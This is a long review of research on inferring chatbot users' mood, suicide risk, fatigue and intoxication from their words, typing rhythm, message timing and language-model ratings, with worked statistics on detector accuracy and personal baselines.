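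None of the five LIWC emotion categories (positive emotion, negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness) changed significantly with the students' reported emotion. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a standardised association as small as 0.11 or 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, so it would probably have detected a link strong enough to be useful. Positive and negative words still showed no significant link when the researchers changed how much speech they required or how close in time it had to be to the report. Comparing students' averages with one another showed no significant link either.

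To check whether the students' reports were poor measures of their feelings, which could have explained the result, the researchers had up to six assistants per student listen to about three minutes of recordings from the same hours and rate the student's emotion. The listeners' ratings followed the students' reports, with a within-person association of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. Both the reports and the recordings therefore contained real information about how the students felt.

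However, the listeners could hear laughter and tone of voice, so their success doesn't prove that the words held the information. Facebook posts allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can compare judges' ratings with dictionary-based word counts for the same text. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, combined posts from 311 people with reports of how they felt during the day. The emotion words in people's posts and their reported feelings did not predict each other. In every analysis, judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict how people felt.

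The posts therefore contained a signal of mood that LIWC's word counts missed. Failing to detect a writer's mood by counting words is poor evidence that the text doesn't reveal it, and a detector that uses the meaning of whole sentences might find it.

Collecting more posts would not make word counts a reliable measure of feelings. In simulations with increasing numbers of observations, Kross and colleagues found that the links between emotion words and feelings became statistically significant, but in three of six models the link ran in the wrong direction. A company with millions of messages could therefore be very confident in a measure that moves opposite to the feelings it is meant to track.

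Human judges also set a modest standard. As a rough guide, suppose a detector picked out the worst fifth of one person's moments, and both its scores and the person's feelings followed bell curves. A correlation of 0.37 between the two would give an AUC of about 0.68, and a correlation of 0.16 would give about 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. The lower correlation is for listeners' ratings of negative emotion, which matters more for detecting distress.

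### Why dictionaries fail, and where they do better

Many emotion words have other uses. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three people checked 1,000 uses of LIWC emotion words in context and judged that about 30% did not express the intended emotion, such as "great" in "a great disaster". Everyday speech also consists largely of practical talk, such as ordering food and making arrangements, and speakers can show emotion through their voice without naming it. People typing to a chatbot can't use their voice this way, so they may express emotion in words more often than speakers do, but those words can still have other meanings.

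Dictionaries do better when people tell stories about emotional events. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared five dictionaries with self-reports in three collections of texts. In the first, people described an occasion when they had rejected somebody. More positive language went with more positive remembered feelings, but the correlations were 0.20 at most. In the second, 49 people talked on camera about some of the best and worst events of their lives, and the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. In the third, strangers had video conversations, saying about 2,800 words each on average, and dictionary scores had no consistent link with how people said they felt.

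The kind of text mattered much more than the choice of dictionary. Stories about a wedding and a funeral differ so much in subject that they are easy to tell apart with a word list, and their narrators probably differ in feeling too. A polite conversation, even a long one, lacks that contrast. Munin and colleagues also averaged feelings over each recording and compared the averages, so the high correlations don't show that a dictionary could track one person's mood from hour to hour.

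### Words on the screens of people at risk

Some researchers look for specific warning words instead of general emotion. *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing as it relates to direct suicide risk assessment* (Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues, 2025) studied 79 adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past month. For 28 days, an app took a screenshot every five seconds while the phone was in use, producing about 7.5 million images. Participants also received questions six times a day about passive suicidal thoughts (such as feeling that life is not worth living), active thoughts of ending their life, and suicide planning.

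Software extracted the text from the screenshots and searched it for words from a list developed for a crisis line. The researchers had divided the list into seven groups, and they estimated between-person and within-person associations separately. The table gives the significant within-person results, which concern times when a person's screen showed more of the words than usual.

| Word group | Passive thoughts | Active thoughts | Planning |
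|---|---|---|---|
| General risk, such as "depressed" | Less likely to be present, but more severe when present | More severe when present | More likely to be present |
| Suicidal thoughts | No clear link | No clear link | More likely to be present |
| Suicide methods | No clear link | Less likely to be present | No clear link |
| Sleep, such as "nightmares" | No clear link | No clear link | More severe when present |
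| Hopelessness, alcohol and drugs, or seeking help | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

The models estimated 42 within-person effects, covering the presence and severity of three outcomes for each of seven word groups. Seven effects were significant, compared with about two expected by chance, and two of the seven went in an unexpected direction. This suggests that the word groups carry some real information, but gives little reason to trust any single group.

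The result for suicide methods probably arose because that group includes everyday words such as "bridge". At least one of its words appeared in 46% of the ten-minute periods that the researchers analysed, which is too often to indicate a crisis. Words about hopelessness appeared in only 0.4% of the periods, which is too rarely to track changes in a person.

People whose screens showed more words about suicidal thoughts tended to report more passive and active suicidal thoughts overall. But increases in these words above a person's own average had no clear link with either kind of thought. A detector built on these words might therefore identify people who are generally at higher risk, but not the times when they are in danger.

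Screenshots also capture what people read, and Ammerman and colleagues did not separate the participants' own words from other people's. Text written by others seems to reveal little about the reader's mood. In *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis*, Džubur and Pejović collected mood reports from 12 people, along with the text on their screens in the five minutes before each report, leaving out messaging apps by default. The sentiment of the text correlated only weakly (0.14) with how pleasant people felt, and not at all with how calm or excited they felt. A language model that estimated mood from the text usually did worse than guessing each person's average. A chatbot has an advantage because it can distinguish the words the user entered from other text.

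### When someone asks how the writer feels

Text is more informative when it answers a direct question about feelings. In *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations*, Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) used 10,108 short texts from 120 American service workers, who were prompted by phone to describe how they currently felt in two or three sentences. Formulas based on embeddings predicted passing states, such as mood and craving for alcohol, with average correlations of 0.34 to 0.39, depending on the model. Even the best model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's ratings. The correlations also combine differences between people with changes within each person, so they may partly reflect recognising workers who usually feel bad.

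Rating scales are an imperfect standard, so when they disagree with a measure based on text, the text measure isn't always wrong. In *Question-based computational language approach outperforms rating scales in quantifying emotional states*, Sikström, Valavičiūtė and colleagues (2024) had 297 people write about depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony and then summarise their text in five words. A program that used such descriptive words identified the right one of the four states 64% of the time, compared with 44% for rating scales. However, the writers may not have felt the state they described while writing about it. Bång, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring momentary feeling in *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*. They reported that language-based measures picked up changes produced in an experiment beyond those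 that rating scales captured.

These results give a chatbot a reason to ask users how they feel before trying to infer their mood from a question on another topic, such as interest rates. But the kind of question and the length of the answer matter. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text as a Complement to Wearable Sensing*, Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) asked 458 students roughly every two weeks what concerned them most. The median answer was three words long, and the most common one-word answer was "money". The students also wore rings that measured their sleep and physical activity, so the study tested text against bodily and behavioural measures, not reported mood.

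Adding the text to a model that already included the time of year explained between 0.05% and 3.7% more of the variance in these measures. Dictionary scores added at most 0.32%, and none of their individual links with sleep or activity remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All the higher figures came from embeddings, which entered the model as 100 or 127 predictors, compared with seven for the dictionary. In an ordinary regression with about 3,000 observations, 127 columns of random numbers would explain roughly 4% of the variance by chance. This comparison is approximate because the students answered repeatedly and the researchers used a model that allows for this. Still, Harry and colleagues calculated the percentages on the data they used to fit the model, so 3.7% is weak evidence that such short answers would help predict these measures in new students.

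### When the text brightens more than the mood

A conversation with a chatbot can change the user's language. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to practise mindfulness with a website, a general chatbot, or a chatbot based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. Forty-two students completed the 30-day trial. They chose one of five emoji to show their mood before and after practising, and a language model scored the sentiment of their first and last messages from 0 to 10.

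| Average change during a session, on a 0–10 scale | Specialised chatbot | General chatbot | Difference between chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's messages | +4.28 | +1.59 | Significant |
| Mood reported by emoji | +0.61 | +0.14 | Not significant |

In a sample of 68 messages, the model's scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with each other, so misreading by the model does not explain the gap. The lack of a difference in reported mood is weak evidence by itself, because only 27 students used the two chatbots and a five-emoji scale cannot record small changes. But the messages of students who used the specialised chatbot improved by seven times as many points as their reported mood, which is a large discrepancy even allowing for differences between the scales.

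The structure of the sessions may explain this. A student might begin by describing a quarrel and end by completing an exercise or thanking the chatbot, so the last message would sound happier whether or not the student felt better. Similarly, the person with the savings might write "Thanks, that's really helpful!" just to be polite. A chatbot that took this as a sign of recovery might drop its precautions while the person was still frightened.

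### What limits the signal

Short messages contain little to measure. In a 20-word text, adding or removing one emotion word changes a dictionary score by five percentage points, so an accidental choice between "fine" and "OK" can change the score a lot. Embeddings also capture little from a one-word message such as "money". More words help only if some of them concern the writer's feelings, as the long conversations between strangers show.

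People also manage the impression they make. *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being* reports that users' life satisfaction correlated with the negative expressions in their posts but not with the positive ones. One plausible explanation is that people post cheerful things for many reasons but complain in public mainly when they mean it. Users may be franker with a chatbot than on Facebook. One student in the mindfulness trial told Ye and colleagues that it was easier to be honest because the chatbot was not a real person. Users might become less frank if they learned that the chatbot was assessing them. Adolescents already alter the spelling of words about suicide to avoid automatic monitoring.

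A detector can also mistake the subject of a message for the writer's feeling. The subject does carry some information. The students in the recording study felt less positive emotion than usual when they talked more about mathematics, and this was one of the few links that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But it probably reflects what mathematics meant to those students, who had homework to finish. A retired engineer who solves puzzles for pleasure might show the opposite pattern.

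*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) measured how often suicide-related words reflect a teenager's current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A word list designed for teenagers flagged 8,247 entries that participants in one group had typed on their phones. Trained staff read these entries and found that only 53% were about suicide. Of those, they estimated that 20% were jokes or exaggeration, such as wanting to die after missing a bus. Only 14.5% sincerely expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The list could not determine how the writer meant the words, but this was the useful distinction. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour made such jokes no more often than the others, but sincere first-person statements were about three times as common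 among them.

The feelings in a message may belong to somebody else. In some of the entries that Bloom and colleagues examined, people offered support to a friend or asked for help on a friend's behalf. The problem also arises with chatbots, because people use them to draft, edit and translate. A user may paste in a furious email from a landlord and ask for a polite reply, or request a sad poem for a funeral they are not attending. A program that scores all the text the user enters would attribute the landlord's anger and the mourners' grief to the user.

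### What a longer chat history can help with

A user's earlier messages help most by showing how that person normally writes. The word "disaster" deserves more attention from someone who never exaggerates than from someone who uses it for every minor annoyance. With enough earlier messages, a detector can measure how far a user's current language departs from their norm.

*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to five adolescents who were hospitalised during suicidal crises while taking part in a phone study. The participants typed an average of about 21,000 entries each. In the ten days before hospitalisation, four of the five used more suicide-related language and expressed more negative sentiment than their own average. For one of them, suicide-related language rose elevenfold the day before. But similar increases occurred at other times, and the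 study had no comparison group of adolescents who stayed out of hospital, so it cannot show how often such increases would be false alarms.

The same study shows a practical advantage of text over surveys. Participants typed something on 96% of the days before hospitalisation but answered survey questions on only 33% of them. People in crisis may stop answering questions about their mood while continuing to write to their friends.

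Context also makes it easier to recognize jokes and to tell whose problem a message describes. Treves and colleagues compared the automatic measures with clinicians' reading of the texts and found that the software had missed conflicts with other people and stress at school, largely because it could not use the rest of the conversation. The phone app recorded only what the participants typed, but a chatbot has both sides of its own conversations. If a user wrote yesterday that their sister was frightened about her savings, a message today about "what she should do" is easier to interpret.

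When messages are short, combining many of them provides a larger sample of words, but it also averages out the changes that the detector is supposed to find. When Singh and colleagues pooled each person's text over the whole study, predictions improved for characteristics such as age and income, which do not change within a day. The Facebook result has a similar limitation, since it linked negative posts from the previous nine to ten months with overall satisfaction with life. A long record can therefore show that a user is often unhappy without showing whether they are unhappy now.

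Past messages help least with people who consistently hide their feelings. If someone writes "I'm fine" on good and bad nights alike, a detector has no change to find, however many messages it has. Past messages can also mislead when the user's circumstances change. Someone with a new job may write more about deadlines and complain more while being happier than before, and a detector would need new reports from the user to detect that the old pattern no longer holds.

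## What do typing rhythm and time of use reveal about fatigue and impairment?

Typing slows measurably late at night and after poor sleep. But a person's ordinary variation can easily hide the change, so slow typing on a given night is weak evidence of fatigue. Keystroke dynamics, the timing of key presses, pauses and corrections, could help with someone who writes "I'm fine" on both good and bad nights, because it does not depend on what they choose to say. However, a chat service normally receives only the finished message and the time it was sent.

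### Measuring a few key presses

Suppose a user types "help" but hits "k" instead of "l" and has to correct it. A keyboard app might record these times, in milliseconds (ms):

| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Flight time before this key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 90 | 90 | – |
| e | 210 | 310 | 100 | 120 |
| k | 400 | 490 | 90 | 90 |
| Backspace | 1,090 | 1,180 | 90 | 600 |
| l | 1,420 | 1,510 | 90 | 240 |
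| p | 1,630 | 1,740 | 110 | 120 |

Hold time is how long a key stays down, here 95 ms on average. Flight time is the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. It averages 234 ms here, but the median is only 120 ms because one long gap raises the average. A pause is a gap longer than a chosen limit. With a limit of 500 ms, this user paused once, just before the correction. The correction rate is the share of key presses that delete something, here one in six. *The Use of Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics*, a year-long study of people with multiple sclerosis, also measures how much people slow down before and after a correction.

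Sleepiness should affect these measures because typing takes attention as well as movement. A writer has to choose a word, send the right finger to the right key and notice mistakes. Sleepy people react more slowly and less consistently, and their attention lapses, so their flight times should be longer and more variable, with more long pauses. Hold time should depend less on the text, since people tend to release a key as soon as they feel it reach the bottom. The correction rate is harder to predict, because a tired person may make more mistakes but notice fewer of them.

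There is some direct evidence that typing reflects mental speed. *Naturalistic smartphone keyboard typing reflects processing speed and executive function* (Ross, Demos and colleagues, 2021) compared the everyday phone typing of 19 people, 11 of whom had bipolar disorder, with their performance on a daily test of connecting numbers and letters in alternating order.

### Typing through the day

*Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017) is by far the largest study. It covered 31,793 Americans who had agreed to link their Bing searches to a Microsoft wristband that tracked their sleep. Over 18 months, the researchers collected data on 3.1 million nights of sleep, 68.8 million keystrokes and 6.9 million clicks on search results. Bing's search box sent each keystroke to the company's servers to fetch suggestions, so the researchers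 could time the gap between keystrokes, which averaged 225 ms. They also timed how long people took to click on a result, which averaged 9.28 seconds.

Someone who gets up at seven has been awake for 17 hours by midnight, so the hour and the time awake usually rise together. To separate them, Althoff and colleagues fitted an additive model:

keystroke time = constant + effect of the key + effect of the time of day + effect of hours since waking + effect of time in bed + error

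The model divided each timescale into short bands and estimated a separate value for each, so the curves could take any shape. It could separate the effects because some people were awake at unusual hours. The table shows the difference between the fastest and slowest points on each curve, with percentages relative to the average time.

| Factor | Keystrokes | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 40 ms (18%) | 2.1 seconds (23%) |
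| Hours since waking | 42 ms (19%) | 1.6 seconds (17%) |
| Time in bed the night before | 12 ms (5%) | 0.25 seconds (3%) |

The study's headline figures mix the two measures. The 23% for time of day comes from clicks, while the 19% for time since waking and the 5% for sleep duration come from keystrokes.

People typed slowest between about 4 and 6 a.m. They sped up rapidly during the first two hours after waking, as grogginess (sleep inertia) wore off, then gradually slowed until about 16 hours after waking. Slow typing can therefore come from someone who has just woken up as well as from someone who needs sleep. People typed fastest after 7 to 7.5 hours in bed and more slowly after shorter or longer nights.

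One short night had a small effect. People who spent at least six hours in bed one night but less than six the next typed 1.2% more slowly the following day than people who spent at least six hours in bed both nights. People who had two short nights in a row typed 4.8% more slowly and took six days to return to normal, probably partly because they also had more short nights during the following week. People who went to bed at least an hour later than usual typed 7.3% more slowly, even when they then spent seven to eight hours in bed.

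The daily pattern remained when Althoff and colleagues compared each user with that user's own average, so it did not arise because night owls are slower typists. However, only 6% of the users were women, and the study covered desktop computers but not phones. The researchers also excluded nights with less than four hours in bed and ended their curve for hours since waking at 16 hours. Their estimates therefore don't cover the sleepless night after which students became more willing to sign a false admission.

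### Why a clear average can misjudge one person

Averaging over millions of keystrokes removes nearly all random variation. If the gaps between keystrokes had a standard deviation of 100 ms, the average of a million independent gaps would typically be off by only 0.1 ms, so a slowdown of 4.8%, or about 11 ms, would be unmistakable.

One person's typing on one night does not benefit from this averaging. Suppose a user's average keystroke time varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 25 ms for reasons unrelated to sleep, such as the subject or the user's hurry. A detector that used typing speed to separate sessions after two short nights from other sessions would have an AUC of about 0.62. If it flagged every session at least 25 ms slower than the user's norm, it would catch 29% of the sessions after short nights and wrongly flag 16% of the others. More typing in the same session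 would not help much, because these factors affect the whole session.

In the same example, the 40 ms effect of time of day would give a fairly high AUC of 0.87 for telling the slowest hour from the fastest. But a chat service can get the hour from a clock, so typing speed adds information about fatigue only when a person types more slowly than they usually do at that hour.

In *Cognitive Performance Measurements and the Impact of Sleep Quality*, Visuri, Koskimäki and colleagues (2025) describe a two-month field study. Participants wore a ring that tracked their sleep, typed on their own phones and took a separate alertness test, in which they responded to a signal as fast as possible. They report that particular sleep measures influenced cognitive performance. Even a real link may be too weak to identify one person's bad night from their typing speed.

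### Waking people from deep sleep

The most impressive figures for individuals come from recordings of just 14 healthy adults aged 20 to 39. Each chose a Wikipedia article and copied it for 15 minutes on their own computer while well rested. That night they texted the experimenters just before going to sleep. A phone call woke them 70 to 80 minutes later, when they were probably in deep sleep, and they typed for another 15 minutes. Everyone repeated both sessions at least a week later.

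The first analysis of these recordings, published in 2015, used only hold times. Groggy typists tended to hold keys longer, and their pattern of hold times was less stable over the session. The researchers used these two features to classify whether a typist had gone from rested to groggy between two sessions or had stayed in the same state. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.93 for the first pair of sessions and 0.91 for the second, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 at best for median hold time alone. But the researchers had tuned the features on the first pair of sessions, and the second pair came from the same 14 people. Also, few chatbot users type continuously for 15 minutes, as these participants did.

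In *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population* (2022), Acien, Morales and colleagues tried to do the same with 150 keystrokes, which take less than a minute to type. Fourteen people are far too few to train a large neural network, so they began with TypeNet, a network trained on about 100,000 people to recognise who is typing. They left TypeNet unchanged and trained one extra layer to place a person's rested samples close together and their groggy samples further away. The detector then measured the distance between two samples from the same person and reported a change of state if that distance exceeded a threshold.

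This detector had an AUC of 0.72 when tested on people it wasn't trained on, with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 73%. It worked well for some participants but failed for others, whose typing changed little when they were groggy. A simpler method given five minutes of typing reached an AUC of 0.78, which suggests that the length of the sample matters at least as much as how sophisticated the network is.

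Acien and colleagues also report 80% for continuous monitoring. They joined 15 rested samples and 15 groggy samples from the same person into an artificial sequence. After each sample, the program added a number to a running total, positive if the sample looked more like that person's groggy typing and negative if it looked more like their rested typing. The program reported fatigue once the total crossed a threshold, usually after three or four groggy samples. At the threshold where the miss rate and false alarm rate were equal, both were 20%. Acien and colleagues subtract this from 100% and call the result an AUC of 80%, but it is the accuracy at one threshold. The calculation also relied on labelled groggy samples from the person being monitored, which a chat service would hardly ever have.

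Sleep inertia is convenient for experiments because it is strong and short-lived, but it differs from exhaustion after a long day. Someone who has been awake for 21 hours may type quite differently from someone just woken from deep sleep by a phone call. Acien and colleagues also applied their detector to the everyday typing of 251 healthy volunteers. Average fatigue scores were lower in the morning and around midday, and higher in the afternoon and at night. That pattern is plausible, but nobody recorded how tired these volunteers were, so the scores cannot be checked for accuracy. Three of the six researchers worked for nQ Medical, a company with a commercial interest in such monitoring.

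*SENSE-42* (2025), a dataset from Queen Mary University of London, allows a better test of ordinary drowsiness because it includes many ratings from each person. Forty-two people spent two hours typing, browsing and managing files on a simulated desktop while researchers recorded their keyboard and mouse use, brain activity, heartbeat and breathing. Every five minutes, participants rated their sleepiness, attentiveness, effort and frustration. This produced about 24 ratings per person and about 1,000 in all, enough to check whether each person's typing changes as they become drowsier.

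Each participant also used both a Windows-style and a Mac-style interface, so researchers can test whether a detector mistakes the effects of an unfamiliar layout for fatigue. Participants had their usual caffeine, and two hours at a desk may make people bored and drowsy but will seldom exhaust them. A detector that performed well on *SENSE-42* would therefore still need testing on people who had been up all night.

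### Typing and mood over weeks

Keyboard apps let researchers follow people for weeks in daily life. Knol, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Smartphone keyboard dynamics predict affect in suicidal ideation*, studied psychiatric outpatients, all assigned female at birth, who had had suicidal thoughts in the past month. The participants answered daily questions about their mood and behaviour and used the BiAffect iPhone keyboard. The researchers reduced 34 questions to five patterns that rose and fell over time. One of these mainly reflected anhedonia, a loss of interest and pleasure.

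They then tested whether eight keyboard measures were linked to each pattern, using 1,794 days of data from 55 people. The measures were the median gap between key presses, the variability of the gaps, the length of the longest gaps, the rates of autocorrection and backspacing, the number of key presses, and how often the phone was moving or upright during typing. Six of the 40 tests were significant at the usual 5% level, when about two would be expected by chance. Only one remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. In that test, anhedonia scores were higher on days when participants' phones moved less while they typed (beta = −0.12, meaning scores were 0.12 units lower for each standard deviation increase in movement).

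This effect is small and does not concern typing rhythm. It may only reflect that people with little motivation stay on the sofa or in bed. Before correction, slower typing was associated with more anhedonia, and faster typing with more irritability and conflict. Neither link is reliable, but if both were real, a detector that treated slow typing as a sign of distress would miss agitated people.

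Fear and excitement may also affect typing. In *The Influence of Emotion on Keyboard Typing*, Lee, Tsui and Hsiao (2015) played emotional sounds to volunteers and found that arousal, or how excited or calm they were, affected how long they held keys down. The person worrying about their savings at 3 a.m. may be both exhausted and frightened, and a change in hold times would not show which caused it.

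### Typing after drinking

Alcohol is easier to study than fatigue in one respect, because a breathalyser can measure it objectively. The best study of phone use under alcohol is *Drunk User Interfaces*, which tested 14 people at various blood alcohol levels over a week. The researchers designed five phone tasks and estimated blood alcohol from people's performance and the phone's sensor readings. Their model accounted for each person's improvement with practice, which could otherwise make someone seem sober after several drinks.

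People did the tasks in an app they opened to be tested, so the phone could record every touch under similar conditions each time. A chatbot conversation has no such standard task. Even a perfect estimate of blood alcohol would not measure judgment directly, because the same level affects regular and occasional drinkers differently.

There is less evidence from ordinary typing. *Towards Intoxication Detection via Non-invasive Natural Typing* (2026) is based on the idea that people have fairly consistent typing styles, which alcohol should disrupt by impairing coordination. The review *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* describes a month-long study of young adults with a history of hazardous drinking, in which heavy drinking was associated with time of day, day of the week, screen-on time and frequency of key presses. Because the first two signals depend only on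 the clock and calendar, a detector could do well in such a group by flagging Saturday nights, but it would also flag people who were sober then.

### What a chat service receives

Most of the studies above used software with access to every key press, which ordinary chat services do not usually collect.

| Signal | Research keyboard app | Ordinary chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Hold times, flight times and pauses | Yes | No |
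| Letters deleted before sending | Yes, as counts and times | No |
| Movement of the phone | Sometimes | No |
| Time of use | Yes | Yes |
| Wording, length and remaining errors | Usually not | Yes |
| Edits to a message after sending | No | Yes, if the service allows them |

According to *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, BiAffect records the timing of typing but never its content. A chat service, by contrast, receives only the finished message. In the earlier example, it would receive the correctly spelt word "help", with no record of the wrong letter or the 600 ms pause before the user deleted it.

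A provider could change this, because a web page can send every keystroke to a server, as Bing's search box does. Whether a chat service may lawfully use such data to assess people is a separate question.

The interval between a chatbot's reply and the user's next message is a poor substitute for typing rhythm. The 20-word message about savings in the previous section has 108 characters, which would take about 24 seconds to type at the average speed in the search-engine study. If it arrived three minutes after the chatbot's last reply, the user could have spent the other two and a half minutes reading, hesitating or doing something else.

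Message times are more informative over a whole day. If a user has written at least once an hour since 6 a.m. yesterday, by 3 a.m. they have probably been awake for about 21 hours, whatever their typing looks like. This may be the best evidence of sleep loss that a chat service normally has, but it works only for heavy users who don't share their account. A long silence is harder to interpret, because the user may have been asleep, at work or talking to someone else.

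The time of day alone is much weaker evidence, as the example of the night-shift nurse shows. People's usual sleep times also matter. In Althoff and colleagues' study, people who usually went to sleep early typed most slowly at about 4 a.m., while those who went to sleep late were slowest between 6 and 7 a.m. The service may also have the wrong time zone for a traveller.

### Other reasons for unusual typing

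A new phone, a cracked screen or a change of keyboard layout can slow someone's typing for days. The software that measures typing can also disturb it. Knol and colleagues lost 44 participants because of missing keyboard data. The known reasons included poor autocorrection and general usability (4 people), needing to type in several languages (6), lacking a suitable device (8) and technical faults (4).

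Autocorrect can hide a drunk user's spelling mistakes from a chat service, and it can add errors to a sober user's message, such as an odd word in place of a surname. Dictation involves no key presses and tends to replace spelling mistakes with wrongly recognised words. People who dictate because they are too tired to type may send longer, better-spelt messages as their condition gets worse.

Someone writing in a second language may pause to search for words and leave more errors in the finished text. Many people switch languages during the day, for example between work and home, so a detector might mistake the pauses and errors in an evening conversation in the weaker language for signs of fatigue.

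A more serious problem is that motor disability from tremor, arthritis or multiple sclerosis can make a person type slowly while their judgment is clear. A detector that compares everyone with the same norm would flag such a person almost every time they wrote. Comparing them with their own past typing is fairer, but their symptoms can also vary from day to day, so slower typing on a painful morning could still look like fatigue. Yang and Qin similarly argue in *Identify user features impacting keystroke, mouse and touchscreen dynamics* that typing behaviour depends on both a user's characteristics and their emotional state, so researchers need to measure how those characteristics affect typing before they can infer emotion from it.

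### How much history a personal baseline needs

A personal baseline describes how someone usually types and how much that varies. The detector subtracts the person's usual value from the current session's value and divides the result by their usual variation. If a user's average gap between keys is normally 225 ms with a standard deviation of 25 ms, a session at 275 ms is two standard deviations slower than usual.

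Each session must contain enough typing to measure. The multiple sclerosis study discarded days with fewer than 50 keystroke events, while Knol and colleagues required 750 key presses a day. Acien and colleagues' detector takes samples of 150 keystrokes. The message about savings would fill only 72% of one, and the detector would pad the rest with zeros. About seven such messages would add up to 750 key presses.

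A few earlier sessions are enough to estimate a person's average fairly well. With only one earlier session, the random error in the comparison is about 41% larger than it would be with a perfectly known average. With five sessions it is about 10% larger, and with 20 it is about 2% larger. Estimating a person's usual variation takes more sessions. That estimate is typically off by about 35% after five sessions and about 16% after 20. These figures assume that the sessions are independent and that the person's habits remain stable.

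Twenty sessions may be enough for a rough baseline, but only for similar circumstances. Typing varies with the hour, so 20 lunchtime conversations are a poor guide to how somebody normally types at 3 a.m. Separate baselines for six parts of the day would take 120 sessions, or 240 for someone who uses both a phone and a laptop. People who rarely write at night would still have almost no baseline for the hours when a detector might be most useful.

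The baseline also has to adjust to real changes, and no update speed is ideal. If it updates slowly, a new phone may trigger false alarms for weeks, but if it updates quickly, lasting exhaustion will soon become part of the baseline. After a month of broken nights with a new baby, Ben's slow typing would match his recent average, and the detector would stop flagging him even though he was as tired as ever.

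## How reliably do language models recognise distress in a conversation?

Language models usually recognise a crisis when the user states it outright. They are less reliable with hints, and they often miss the first message that shows signs of trouble. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models with clinicians, and very little from comparing them with the people who wrote the messages.

Researchers have to test separately whether a model rates distress consistently, whether clinicians agree with its ratings, and whether the ratings match what the writer felt. A model might rate the distress in the message about the savings at 7 out of 10 on one reading and 4 on the next. Even if it answers 7 every time, a clinician might see no distress in the message. And even if the clinician agrees with the model, the writer might have felt calm.

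### Does a model give the same rating twice?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) measured how much this affects ratings of callers. They divided 15 Polish call-centre conversations, lasting 52 minutes in total, into 552 segments. Three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) received the recordings with accurate transcripts and rated every segment four times. The ratings covered 213 measures, from the number of words to the caller's emotions.

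The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC) for each measure. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between segments. The rest comes from the model rating the same segment differently. For a single rating, the formula is:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

Here k is the number of times the model rates each segment. W is the variance among repeated ratings of the same segment, and B is the variance of the segments' average ratings, multiplied by k. An ICC of 1 means repeated ratings are identical, and an ICC near 0 means two ratings of the same segment differ about as much as ratings of two different segments. For the average of all k ratings, the ICC is (B − W) / B, which is higher because averaging partly cancels out random errors.

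For example, a model might rate distress from 0 to 10. If the messages' long-run average ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and repeated ratings of any one message also have a standard deviation of 2, then with four ratings per message, W is 4 and B is 20. The ICC is therefore 0.5 for one rating and 0.8 for the average of four. If a chatbot takes precautions when a single rating is 7 or above, a message with a long-run average of 6 will trigger them about 31% of the time. Yet the same random errors would typically shift the average for 1,000 users by only 0.06 points. A company could use this measure to check whether its users were more distressed in December than in June, but not to decide how to answer one user's question about their savings.

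Krzemińska and colleagues called a measure excellent if its ICC was at least 0.9. Only 31 of the 213 measures (15%) reached that level for a single rating in all three models. At least 18 of the 31 were counts or lengths, such as the number of words in a turn, which ordinary software can calculate without error. Averaging four ratings raised the number of excellent measures to 89.

The results for emotion matter more here. "Tone" in this table means how positive or negative the emotion was.

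| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current turn, one rating | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emotional tone, one rating | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Shift in emotional tone, one rating | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| Shift in emotional tone, average of four ratings | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.58 |

The models were fairly consistent in rating a caller's tone but not in judging whether it had changed, which is what a detector of passing states has to identify. This may be partly because a change is the difference between two ratings, so it contains the errors of both. If ratings of two neighbouring segments each have an ICC of 0.90, have the same spread, and correlate at 0.80, the reliability of their difference is only (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50.

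The short length of the calls may also have lowered these figures. Calls lasted three and a half minutes on average, and few callers may have changed mood in that time. When there is little real variation, even small errors produce a low ICC.

All three models are now old, and the version of GPT-4o audio dates from December 2024. Newer models may be more consistent, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gave excellent single ratings on 126 measures and its predecessor on only 46. But for measures of users' lasting preferences and style, the average ICC fell from 0.98 in the older Gemini model to 0.85 in the newer one. The models also used their scales differently. Of the 31 measures that were excellent in all three, only nine had nearly the same values in every pair of models, so a developer who switches models cannot assume that a threshold of 7 still means the same thing.

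Models agree more often on the simpler question of whether a conversation contains a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged 3,000 items and gave different answers on only 6.8% of them. However, Claude flagged 16.2% of the items and GPT-5 flagged 10.7%, so a service that sent flagged items to human reviewers would have sent about 50% more using Claude than using GPT-5.

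### Crises in a single message

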